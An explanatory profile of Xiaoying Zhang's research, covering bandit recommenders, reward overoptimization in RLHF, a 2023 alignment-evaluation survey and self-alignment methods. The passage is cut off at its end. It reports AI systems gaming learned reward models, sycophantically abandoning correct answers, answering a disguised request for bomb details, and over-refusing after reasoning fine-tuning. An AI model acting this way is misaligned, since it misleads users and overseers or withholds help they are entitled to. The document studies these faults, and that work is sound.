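# Xiaoying Zhang: research on alignment evaluation, self-alignment and reward overoptimization

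## Who Xiaoying Zhang is, and the early work on learning from feedback

Xiaoying Zhang is a computer scientist who studies systems that learn from human feedback. Zhang's first papers were about recommender systems, which pick items such as news articles or restaurants for a user. In 2023, at ByteDance Research, part of the Chinese company behind TikTok, Zhang began to publish on large language models, the programs that answer questions and follow instructions after training on vast amounts of text. This later work is about alignment, or making a model behave as its developers and users intend, including being truthful and safe. Zhang co-wrote "Trustworthy LLMs", a 2023 survey on how to evaluate alignment, and a 2024 paper on models that align themselves from a few examples. Zhang is also joint first author of AdvPO, a 2024 training method that allows for errors in a learned measure of quality.

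Zhang's early work on recommender systems and later work on language models share a problem. A recommender learns from clicks, and a language model can learn from people's comparisons of its answers. Both act on an estimate of what people want, and that estimate is more accurate in some cases than in others. Much of Zhang's work is about measuring where it is inaccurate.

### Which papers are Zhang's

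Xiaoying Zhang is a common name, and two people who have it published on alignment within weeks of each other. One published the AdvPO paper, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, with Ton and colleagues in March 2024, and lists a ByteDance Research affiliation and a company email address. The other, called the namesake from here on, had posted *Self-Alignment for Factuality* with Baolin Peng and others a month earlier. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* presents a method for reducing false statements. The namesake lists an address in systems engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and did the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab.

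The namesake's earlier papers are on a different subject, dialogue systems. The *Xiaoying Zhang* page of the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, lists a 2022 paper on dialogue systems that keep learning after deployment and a 2023 paper on building dialogue systems by prompting a language model. Helen Meng of CUHK and Baolin Peng co-authored both, as well as the factuality paper. Zhang has instead written with Yang Liu, Hang Li, Hongning Wang and John C.S. Lui. No paper listed for 2018 to 2024 on the *Xiaoying Zhang* page of dblp, a large computer science bibliography, has both Meng and any of these four as co-authors. Because the two Zhangs have different employers, addresses and circles of colleagues, they are very unlikely to be the same person.

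Zhang's training has to be inferred, but the evidence is good. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a paper on recommendation, lists its first author in CUHK's computer science department and says the work was done during an internship at ByteDance AI Lab. The co-authors are Hong Xie, Hang Li of ByteDance, and Lui, a CUHK professor. Both Zhangs therefore seem to have passed through the same university, in different departments, which is probably how their papers came to be mixed up. Li also co-wrote the 2023 survey, which hints that the 2020 intern later joined ByteDance. *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues), presented at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, links the 2020 author to the AdvPO paper more firmly. It gives the same email address for Zhang as the AdvPO paper and lists all three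 co-authors from 2020.

This shows that the 2023 paper is Zhang's and that the 2020 paper very probably is too. The identification still rests on bylines, with no profile or thesis record to confirm it. dblp cannot confirm it either, because its page combines everyone named Xiaoying Zhang, including radio engineers and hydrologists, and its editors warn that they have not matched the entries to individual people.

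It is unclear where Zhang works now. Two 2025 papers on that page could be Zhang's: the technical report on Seed1.5-VL, a ByteDance model, and *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, which shares a co-author with it. The ByteDance connection suggests that they are, but both papers concern models that handle images as well as text, as does one of the namesake's papers from that year, so neither can be safely attributed. The page's two 2026 entries are about radio signals and evidently belong to someone else. Zhang's own opinions are just as hard to identify, because they have to be inferred from papers written with others.

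### Contextual bandits and the confidence width

The 2020 paper starts from a standard problem in machine learning, the contextual bandit. A system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well that option did, but not how the others would have done. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), so researchers call the options arms. In news recommendation, each arm is an article. A list of d numbers, the context vector x, describes the article and the user, and the reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the difference between the expected reward of the best available arm and that of the chosen arm, summed over T rounds.

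LinUCB, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues set out to improve, assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, xᵀθ, where the vector θ stands for the user's tastes. The system estimates θ from past rounds by regression. It also needs to know how far to trust a prediction about a new article, and for that it computes a confidence width:

√(xᵀM⁻¹x), where M = cI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The matrix M records the context vectors tried so far (I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant that keeps M invertible). The width is the length of x measured against that record, so it is small when past data cover the direction of x well and large when they cover it poorly.

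Suppose there are only two features, sport and opera, c is 1, and the user has seen 99 articles purely about sport and none about opera. M then has 100 in the sport position and 1 in the opera position. The width is 0.1 for another sport article and 1 for an opera article. With high probability, the prediction error will be less than the width multiplied by a factor α, which depends on how sure one wants to be.

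LinUCB picks the arm with the largest value of prediction plus α times width, so it favours options it has little data on. A system that always took the highest estimate might drop opera for good after one unlucky showing and never gather the data to correct the mistake. The width term acts as a bonus that leads LinUCB to try opera again, which benefits both the user and the system if the user likes it. Even a poor recommendation provides information, which reduces the width and therefore the bonus.

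### ConUCB: asking the user now and then

This exploration exposes the user to many unwanted articles. ConUCB, the algorithm in the 2020 paper, reduces their number by occasionally asking the user directly about a key-term, such as whether they want news about basketball. One answer is relevant to many articles, including ones whose context vectors lie far apart, such as a match report and a piece on basketball shoes, which LinUCB treats as quite different.

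A table of weights links each article to its key-terms, and the algorithm treats the expected answer about a key-term as the weighted average of the user's expected rewards on the linked articles. It first runs a regression on the answers alone to get a rough vector of the user's taste. A second regression, on the clicks, refines the estimate but penalizes differences from that rough vector. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, with a higher λ giving the clicks more weight. The confidence width has one part for noise in the clicks and another for error in the rough vector, and the second part shrinks faster.

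When ConUCB asks a question, it picks the key-term whose answer would most reduce the expected squared error of its predictions for the articles available in that round. A closed-form formula gives this choice, so the system does not need to simulate possible answers. A schedule b(t) limits the total number of questions the system may have asked by round t, with an average of no more than one per recommendation.

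Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. For λ up to one half, and leaving out constants, it is √(dT log T) multiplied by

(1 − √λ)·√(d + log T) + √λ·√(d log T)

For LinUCB the second factor is √(d log T). The improvement comes from replacing a product with a sum under the first root. With 50 features and 1,000 rounds, √(d log T) is about 18.6 and √(d + log T) is about 7.5. The improvement is limited because the old term remains, with weight √λ. For a fixed λ, the bound falls by a constant factor and grows with T at the same rate as before. The bound also doesn't show why asking more questions should help, since the number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, where more questions make the bound very slightly worse.

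In experiments on synthetic data with 5,000 arms, 500 key-terms and 200 simulated users, LinUCB had the highest regret and ConUCB the lowest. A method that asks about extra articles instead of key-terms fell in between, as did three variants of ConUCB with other rules for choosing the question. Asking more questions lowered regret, and early questions helped more than late ones. A schedule that asked five questions every 50 rounds, for a total of 100 by round 1,000, did much worse than one that asked roughly 30, most of them near the start.

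The two tests on real data used simulated user responses. One drew on Yelp, the restaurant review site, with 1,998 users, 25,160 restaurants and 342,237 reviews, and used 1,004 restaurant categories as key-terms. ConUCB again had the lowest regret. But the team fitted a linear taste vector to each user's ratings and generated both the rewards and the answers from it, so the simulated users matched ConUCB's assumptions about users exactly.

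The Toutiao test is better in this respect, because it used 2,000 users' actual reading behaviour in December 2017, about 8.5 million records. At each round the algorithm chose among 50 articles, and the team scored it on clicks relative to a random policy. ConUCB came first here too. Two of the more sophisticated variants did worse than choosing key-terms at random, because they kept choosing terms linked to large groups of articles. As in the other tests, the answers to the questions were simulated, here from the same users' reading in November. LinUCB had no access to the November records, so some of ConUCB's lead over it may come from the extra month of data.

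### The same width as a reason for caution

By 2023 Zhang was using the width in the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues studied a recommender that cannot try anything new and has to learn from a log of what an older system showed and what users did. The standard correction weights each logged event by the new system's probability of showing the item divided by the old system's. Engineers often have to estimate the old probabilities because nobody recorded them, and small estimates distort the weights most. If the true probability was 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the event gets ten times the weight it should. On KuaiRec, a public recommendation dataset, the rarest items had both the lowest estimated probabilities and the most uncertain ones.

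UIPS computes a width, √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g comes from the last layer of the neural network that estimates the old probabilities. This width sets a range that very likely contains the true probability. For each event, UIPS then chooses the weight that minimizes the worst-case value of an error bound over that range. Events with a large probability ratio lose weight as uncertainty rises. When the ratio is not large, uncertain events gain weight because the usual correction tends to undercount them.

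The measured benefit was small on synthetic data. In one setting, 56.1% of the top five recommendations were relevant, against 55.8% for the best competing method, and in another, 54.3% were, against 54.1%. The language model work reused the pairing of a worst-case objective with an uncertainty width that takes little compute to get from a network's last layer.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

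Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a learned approximation of human judgment. Zhang and colleagues describe three steps in the AdvPO paper. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as well-written summaries.

Next they build the reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer. The developers assume that some true reward r lies behind these choices and that it follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

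P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. People choose y₁ about 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts a network so that its rewards make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The network is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top. The copy turns the prompt and response into a vector, the embedding e(x, y), and the extra layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The predicted reward is therefore linear in the embedding, just as LinUCB's prediction is linear in the context vector.

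In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the fine-tuned model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

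The weak point is the reward model, which was trained on a finite set of comparisons. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. PPO trains the policy to raise that score, so it reinforces overrated responses as well as good ones. Reward overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising this proxy reward while true quality, the gold reward, falls. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it penalizes distance from the starting model whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

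A bandit algorithm can use optimistic reward estimates because the next click corrects them. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while PPO runs and no person checks the new responses, so an overrated answer keeps its inflated score and the model learns to produce it more often.

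## The 2023 survey on how to evaluate alignment

A reward model can overrate an answer without any sign of the error, so developers have to check the finished model by other means. In 2023 they had no agreed list of things to check. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) described this as a practical obstacle to deploying language models. OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4 before releasing it, but little guidance existed on how to tell whether a model's answers fit social norms, values and regulations. A common rule of thumb was that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. But "harmless" includes many kinds of harm, and a developer can train hard against one while neglecting another. In the alignment data published by the AI company Anthropic, violence came up very often, while child abuse and self-harm hardly appeared.

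Zhang is the fourth of nine authors, all at ByteDance Research. Yang Liu and Yuanshun Yao co-led the work. The paper does not identify Zhang's contributions, so the views in it can only be attributed to the group.

### What counts as alignment

Liu and colleagues use alignment in its usual sense of matching human intentions, but they apply the word broadly. Their taxonomy has seven categories and 29 sub-categories. They chose these by considering how many uses of language models each kind of failure would damage, and by reading literature in fields from information security to moral philosophy. The examples below come from their own trials in mid-2023.

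| Category | Sub-categories | One of them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 5 | Sycophancy | ChatGPT gave 10 × 10 + 5 as 105, then apologized and switched when the user suggested 150 |
| Safety | 6 | Violence | ChatGPT refused to explain how to make a nuclear bomb, but gave details to a user who asked which materials not to sell |
| Fairness | 4 | Disparate performance | ChatGPT told a decent joke in English and, in Chinese, one whose pun works only in English |
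| Resistance to misuse | 4 | Cyberattacks | GPT-3 wrote code for flooding a server with traffic |
| Explainability and reasoning | 3 | Limited causal reasoning | A version of GPT-3, trying to make a sad sentence happy, wrote that a postponed baseball game left fans excited |
| Social norms | 3 | Unawareness of emotions | An older chatbot told a user who felt self-hatred after failing an exam that failing was a good thing |
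| Robustness | 4 | Paradigm and distribution shifts | ChatGPT named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the top scorer in NBA history, which was out of date |

Another 2023 survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models*, has only four headings for alignment evaluation: ethics, bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The longer list covers more problems, but it also counts some lack of ability as misalignment. Poor causal reasoning, for instance, is usually a limit on what a model can do, whatever its developers intended.

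The categories also overlap. Advice on kidnapping a child could go under violence, unlawful conduct or harm to minors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they kept harm to minors separate because of its importance, although the law already covers it. The overlap matters little in a checklist, but if someone averaged the categories into a single score, one failure could count several times.

Truthfulness comes under reliability, which has five parts. Misinformation means false statements that a model makes because it lacks the right facts; falsehoods that a malicious user requests count as misuse. Hallucination means content that conflicts with the source material or that no source supports. The other parts are inconsistency, miscalibration and sycophancy. The group attribute sycophancy mostly to training that makes models so obedient to users that they disregard the truth, and add that RLHF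 may reward agreement.

Reliability therefore covers both factuality and honesty. ChatGPT had the right answer to the sum and abandoned it, which is a different fault from not knowing the answer. Factuality and honesty are hard to separate in practice. *Can I trust AI?* (2025), a thesis on testing language models, notes that people often conflate hallucination with factuality problems, which makes it hard to evaluate models consistently.

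### Eight tests on six models

Liu and colleagues tested eight sub-categories, using models they had accessed between May and July 2023. They ranked six models from least to most aligned, going by what the developers had said publicly:

- davinci, the original GPT-3
- OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta
- text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 with some alignment training
- flan-t5-xxl, from Google
- ChatGPT
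- GPT-4

Human labelling was too slow, so the group used language models for most of the work. Text-davinci-003 or GPT-4 supplied the material for most of the questions, and GPT-4 judged most of the free-text answers. People audited the results, but the group does not report how often the auditors disagreed with GPT-4.

Unlike the other tests, the hallucination test used 300 questions from an existing public benchmark. Each question came with a short passage and two answers, one correct and one hallucinated. A model failed if it picked the hallucinated answer or replied with something irrelevant. GPT-4 scored highest, and davinci and OPT-1.3B did worst. The survey gives the scores only in a bar chart, without exact percentages, and the chart's axis is mislabelled as the share of refusals.

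Recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, so this test probably overstates how well the models avoid hallucination. TrustLLM, a later benchmark, found that most models hallucinate less on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended tasks such as dialogue. The test also counts irrelevant replies as hallucinations, which penalizes davinci for failing to follow instructions even if it would not have made anything up.

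For safety, the group had text-davinci-003 extract keywords from Anthropic's data, then cleaned the list by hand because many fitted badly. They put the keywords into templates such as "Write an unethical question that involves revenge", from which text-davinci-003 wrote 984 test questions. They chose this model because it could follow the instruction and was still willing to produce offensive questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained anything harmful. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave safe answers almost 100% of the time. However, most of the questions were blunt requests, and the nuclear bomb example shows that ChatGPT could refuse a blunt request and still answer a disguised one.

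Fairness scores were much lower. The group turned stereotypes about women into 361 multiple-choice questions, such as who is more emotional in relationships, and counted a refusal to choose as the right answer. Refusal rates ran from about 30% to 60%. The paper's main text reports that more aligned models refused more often, but this conflicts with the chart's caption, which singles out GPT-4 as doing especially badly, for unclear reasons.

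The calibration test reused these questions to compare the confidence a model stated in words with the probability it assigned to each option. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the group estimated that probability by asking each question 20 times. Text-davinci-003 showed the closest match of the three models that could do the task. The test did not check how often the answers were right, which calibration in the usual sense also requires. Liu and colleagues point out that stated and internal confidence can agree and both be wrong.

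### Where the more aligned models did worse

The survey found that more aligned models tended to be more trustworthy overall, but unevenly. The clearest exceptions came from the misuse tests, in which the researchers ran 100 prompts, five times each, for each of four purposes: false stories about celebrities, recruitment posts for terrorism, extreme political arguments, and cyberattack code. ChatGPT and GPT-4 resisted well on all but the political arguments, where more aligned models were more likely to comply.

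GPT-4 complied with one political prompt to argue that all welfare programs should end. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, but many people would call the request legitimate, so the result depends partly on which opinions text-davinci-003 had listed as extreme.

Davinci also beat text-davinci-003 on the other three purposes by producing nonsense. When a prompt requested false stories about the singer Miley Cyrus, davinci wrote about other things, and GPT-4 recorded a refusal. In another published sample, flan-t5-xxl answered a request for attack code with meaningless lines, and GPT-4 recorded no refusal. The same kind of failure could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how GPT-4 classified it. The group reasonably conclude from davinci's result that training a model to follow instructions without also making it trustworthy can increase the harm it does.

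Alignment made no obvious difference to how much the models copied. The group gave each model 350-character passages from 1,000 places in the first Harry Potter book and compared the next 50 characters of its output with the original. Davinci's continuation was more than 90% similar in nearly 20% of cases, and GPT-4's in 18%. Copying here probably depends on whether the book was in the training data.

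In the test of robustness to typos, GPT-4 added misspellings to 1,000 sentences, and each model had to say whether the original and misspelled versions made sense. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprisingly vulnerable, mostly because they answered "no" to the misspelled version. Some of those sentences were so garbled that "no" is arguably a fair answer.

GPT-4's double role caused more problems in the causal reasoning test. It wrote the 300 pairs of events and the labels used as the answer key. The harder question was whether changing the second event would require changing the first to keep the sentence consistent. GPT-4 got under 70% right. It may have reasoned badly or mislabeled some pairs, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

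The models at the top of the ranking were also the most capable, and they had different training data and developers. Their better scores could come from any of these differences, which limits what the results can show about alignment.

### Turning test answers into training data

The tests already produce labelled answers, so Liu and colleagues proposed using those answers for training. A prompt and its answer become a negative example if GPT-4 finds harm in the answer, and a positive example otherwise. A developer could use these examples to target a particular weakness instead of relying on general training to fix it.

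They tried it for safety on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They first fine-tuned the model with supervised learning on good answers to 433 prompts, then trained it with PPO, using a reward model trained on good and bad answers to 443 prompts. GPT-4 compared the results on 100 new prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and they dropped any pair where its choice changed with the order. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model on 71% of prompts and the original on 13%. It preferred the PPO model to the fine-tuned one by only 38% to 32%. For LLaMA-7B, a larger model that received only fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version's answers 78% of the time.

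The fine-tuning effect is large, but the gain from PPO is six prompts out of 100, which chance could easily produce. GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so a model that had only learned to fit GPT-4's quirks would look safer. Human ratings of the final answers would have been a better check, and the group itself says that human reviewers would be slower but more accurate.

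### How the scores and the taxonomy have aged

These scores come from six models that are now long out of date, and some results were already changing while the group were writing. They noticed that ChatGPT's website had started to interrupt attempts to extract Harry Potter line by line, which an earlier version had not done. They also published their test data, so later models may have trained on the questions. *Can I trust AI?* identifies such leakage as a long-term problem for many benchmarks. It would help if testers generated new questions from the templates each time.

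The taxonomy has lasted better. In February 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository (2026), a collection of frameworks for classifying AI risks, featured all 29 sub-categories on a page also titled *Trustworthy LLMs*. This shows continued interest in the taxonomy but isn't evidence that its categories are the right ones.

### Later evidence on whether alignment training helps

Testing the same model before and after alignment training is a better way to isolate the training's effect. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with four open models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's general comparisons, using either PPO or DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

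Only one of five measures, recognizing morally wrong actions, clearly improved. Before training, the models failed to recognize them 56.8% of the time. That fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, an average improvement of about 31%. Toxicity barely changed. Stereotypical bias rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leakage of private information rose by 12%. The initial fine-tuning caused most of the increase in bias and the drop in truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the privacy loss.

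Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy caused the rise in bias, since the test asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes. The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics. The ethics test asked whether an action was against human morality, and because every action in it was wrong, the correct answer was always "yes". A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would do better on ethics and worse on bias, even if its moral judgment hadn't changed.

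Even so, the results support the 2023 group's argument for testing each category separately. They also fit the group's view that alignment depends heavily on the training data, because people making general comparisons were not checking for privacy or stereotypes. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to much larger models, although Li and colleagues expect similar trends.

Alignment can also weaken when developers later train a model for another purpose. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with the instruction-following models they were built from. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning raised the average toxicity score from 17.7% to 41.9% under ordinary instructions. Accuracy on short ethics questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, largely because refusals rose from 0.5%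 to 82.7%. Leaks of private data rose from about 22% to 83%, even with three examples showing the model how to protect it.

The damage varied with the training method. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised toxicity less, to 31.4%, but increased stereotyping the most. The summary chart shows declines on all six dimensions studied, but the safety result comes from models trained on a stronger model's outputs, the stereotyping result from reinforcement learning, and the other four from fine-tuning. The chart therefore does not show that any one method worsened all six. Under ordinary instructions, the fine-tuned models stereotyped slightly less than their baselines, at 4.5% against 4.9%.

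Kini and colleagues also found that models whose answers had moved further from the baseline, as measured by KL divergence, often lost more trustworthiness. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests after each new round of training, but they seem to do this only in part. Kini and colleagues checked the reports for eight model families and found safety results for five, stereotyping results for three, and no results on toxicity, privacy or machine ethics.

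## Two self-alignment papers of early 2024

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which answers were good when they turned their 2023 test answers into training data. Self-alignment doesn't need a stronger model as a judge, because the model trains on examples or judgments it produced itself. Two papers from early 2024 use this approach. Zhang co-wrote one, which aims to make a model safer and more helpful from a few examples. A different researcher with the same name led the other, which aims to make a model state fewer falsehoods.

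In *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could align itself in a new area from fewer than 100 examples. Earlier self-alignment methods also started from little data, but they relied on written rules. One of them used a model with 65 billion parameters and 16 general principles written by people, plus more for particular tasks. Small models follow abstract rules badly but can imitate examples, so the new method, ISARA, uses only examples. Zhang is the fifth of seven authors, and the paper does not list individual contributions.

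### How ISARA grows its training data

In the main tests ISARA starts with 64 question-answer pairs. Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees eight existing pairs and writes a new question in the same vein. It does this 512 times.
2. For each new question, a separate embedding model finds the most similar existing questions. These go into the prompt with their answers, and the model answers the new question by imitating them. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt guide the model without changing its weights.
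3. A filter removes questions that duplicate or closely resemble earlier ones, answers that merely repeat the question, and anything under five words.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the surviving pairs and the original 64 together.

The updated model then starts the next round. The loss in step 4 is L(θ, Dₖ) + γL(θ, D₀), where θ is the model's weights, Dₖ is the new batch and D₀ is the original set. The team set γ to 1, so the two losses have equal weight regardless of the number of new pairs.

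The team tested safety on three difficult categories from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful prompts, with 250 test prompts in each. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier trained on the same dataset labeled harmful.

| Category | Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the 64 pairs | ISARA | Similar examples in prompt, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | LLaMA-7B | 37.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
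| Discrimination | OPT-6.7B | 47.2 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| Hate speech | LLaMA-7B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Hate speech | OPT-6.7B | 24.4 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| Unethical behaviour | LLaMA-7B | 24.8 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Unethical behaviour | OPT-6.7B | 24.0 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

ISARA beat ordinary fine-tuning every time. It beat the method in the last column, which generates ISARA's training answers, in only four of the six rows, although Guo and colleagues say that it beat this method too. Training in one category also reduced harm in the others, with no loss of helpfulness as scored by a separate reward model.

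The truthfulness results are weaker. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as which blood type makes the best chief executives. The team scored each answer by its word overlap with the nearest true reference answer minus its overlap with the nearest false one. ISARA raised LLaMA-7B's score from −7.56 to +3.82, but putting similar examples in the prompt gave a higher score of +5.21. OPT-6.7B only improved from −7.82 to −5.88, so its answers still resembled the false references more. Word overlap is a crude measure of truth, since a model can score well by habitually denying the premise.

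On instruction-following, GPT-4 preferred ISARA's answers to those of the fine-tuned models and the prompting methods. The paper shows the win rates only in a chart.

### What stops errors from compounding

A bad answer in round one becomes training data and can also become an example for answers in round two. ISARA partly protects against this by including the original pairs in every fine-tuning step and using them for at least half the examples in each prompt. It also halves the learning rate after each round. The loop ends when fewer than 30% of the new pairs pass the filter or, in the safety tests, after four rounds.

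ISARA's filter checks only length and repetition, so it does not detect wrong answers. In one published sample, the prompt requested an analysis of the cinematography of *Dead Poets Society*. Before ISARA training, LLaMA-7B replied with a question about what cinematography meant. After training, it wrote a fluent paragraph that cited a scene in which two of the schoolboys fall in love, which is not in the film.

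The loop helped overall across two rounds. LLaMA-7B gave harmful answers 5.6% of the time on average after two rounds of 512 new examples each, compared with 12.8% after a single round of 1,024. In the smallest model tested, with 350 million parameters, the rate rose from 29.5% to 34.9% before falling to 22.1%. The published tables cover only two rounds, so they cannot show whether errors build up over a longer run.

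### Knowing a fact and stating it

*Self-Alignment for Factuality*, by Zhang and seven co-authors, appeared at the ACL conference in 2024 and forms a chapter of Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*. Unlike ISARA, the paper's method has the model judge its own answers before training on them.

The paper starts from a gap between what a model knows and what it says. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, which suggests that it has the fact but does not state it reliably. If the model can recognize the better answer, its own judgment can serve as a training signal. For biographies, the method works like this:

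1. The model writes 30 different answers to the same prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into short claims and turns each claim into a question.
3. The model sees each question with the claim as a proposed answer and has to choose "A. True" or "B. False". The probability it gives to "A" is p(True).
4. The average p(True) over all the claims becomes the answer's score.
5. The top-scoring answers become the preferred ones (the top half for LLaMA2-7B), and each forms a pair with every answer from the rest. Thirty answers give up to 15 × 15 = 225 pairs.

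Suppose one biography of Marie Curie contains three claims: she was born in Warsaw, she won two Nobel Prizes, and she was born in 1870. The model gives these claims p(True) values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, which average 0.70. A second biography has the same first two claims but gives the correct birth year, 1867, which gets 0.85 and brings its average to 0.90. If the two biographies fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, they form a pair in which the second is preferred.

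Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss over all the pairs:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))]

Here y₁ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y₂ the other, π is the policy, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each ratio is an answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. DPO treats β times the log of that ratio as the answer's reward and uses it in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score.

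Before training, both ratios are 1, and the loss for the Curie pair is −log σ(0), about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better biography by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. With a larger β, the same change in probabilities affects the loss more, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### Teaching the model to judge itself

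All of this depends on p(True), and before tuning the model was overconfident. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage, self-knowledge tuning (SK-Tuning). They took 82,362 questions from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a collection of hard tasks, and sampled 30 answers to each. A smaller language model compared each answer with a reference answer. If the two meant the same thing, training raised the probability of "True" relative to "False". Otherwise, it did the reverse.

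The team kept repeated answers in the data. If 24 of the 30 samples give the right answer, it appears 24 times, so the data reflect how reliably the model knows it.

One test of self-evaluation is how often a model gives a correct answer a higher p(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. For LLaMA2-7B, SK-Tuning raised this from 51.33% to 59.02% on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, from 52.75% to 60.40% on medical exam questions, and from 79.76% to 84.65% on common-sense questions. Calibration also improved on the common-sense questions, the only set for which the paper plots it. The tuned model judges its own answers fairly well on common-sense questions, but only a little better than chance on the other two sets.

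The paper also concludes that evaluating facts is easier than generating them. Its evidence is that, after SK-Tuning, judging each option separately gave higher scores than choosing a letter on five multiple-choice tests. But choosing a letter isn't really generation, and before SK-Tuning, judging each option separately gave slightly lower scores on two of the five.

### What the training changed

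The main results for LLaMA2-7B come from 735 TruthfulQA questions and 100 biographies. FActScore is the percentage of a biography's claims that a reference source supports, averaged over biographies. DoLa is a competing method that contrasts the outputs of different layers and does not change the model's weights.

| Measure | Base model | DoLa | Self-alignment without SK-Tuning | Self-alignment with SK-Tuning |
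|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 28.90 | 31.10 | 43.15 | 44.10 |
| Truthful short answers (%) | 50.41 | 47.53 | 44.52 | 55.07 |
| Informative short answers (%) | 88.22 | 94.66 | 94.93 | 98.08 |
| Correct facts per biography | 8.84 | 8.74 | 8.46 | 12.12 |
| Incorrect facts per biography | 12.65 | 11.85 | 11.17 | 14.44 |
| FActScore (%) | 40.54 | 38.99 | 42.73 | 46.50 |

The full method improved multiple-choice accuracy by 15.2 percentage points over the base model. The paper reports "roughly 13%", which matches the margin over DoLa. Some of the gain may come from a change in scoring. The base model's choice was the option with the highest probability as text, while the trained model's was the option with the highest p(True).

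A larger share of the facts in the biographies was correct, but the number of errors also rose, with about 3.3 more correct facts and 1.8 more incorrect ones. Averaging p(True) allows this because it rewards a high share of true claims without limiting the number of false ones. With the older LLaMA-7B, by contrast, incorrect facts fell from 16.92 to 13.49 and correct ones rose from 7.70 to 8.54.

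SK-Tuning mattered most when the model wrote its own answers. Without it, truthfulness on short answers fell almost six points below the base model's. Two variants that picked preferred answers by their agreement with other samples also lowered truthfulness, to about 44.5%, although the paper says both consistently improved factuality. They did raise a combined score that also rewards informative answers.

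### How much human labelling it needs

According to the paper's conclusion, the method works without external knowledge or human intervention. *URPO* (2025), a later paper on combining a model's roles as writer and judge, also describes the method as requiring no human annotations. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) lists it in a comparison table as needing no outside reward model or verifier during training.

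That is fair for the DPO stage, but SK-Tuning checks nearly 2.5 million sampled answers against reference answers, which are external knowledge. GPT-3.5 also extracts the claims and writes the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the example biographies in the prompts. The extraction at least seems reliable, since the team checked 208 claims by hand and found that all were faithful to the biographies and only eight were ambiguous.

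The narrower claim, that the method needs no labelled answers for the task at hand, is correct. The version without SK-Tuning comes closest to the broad claim, but it raised FActScore by only about two points.

### More factual, but not more honest

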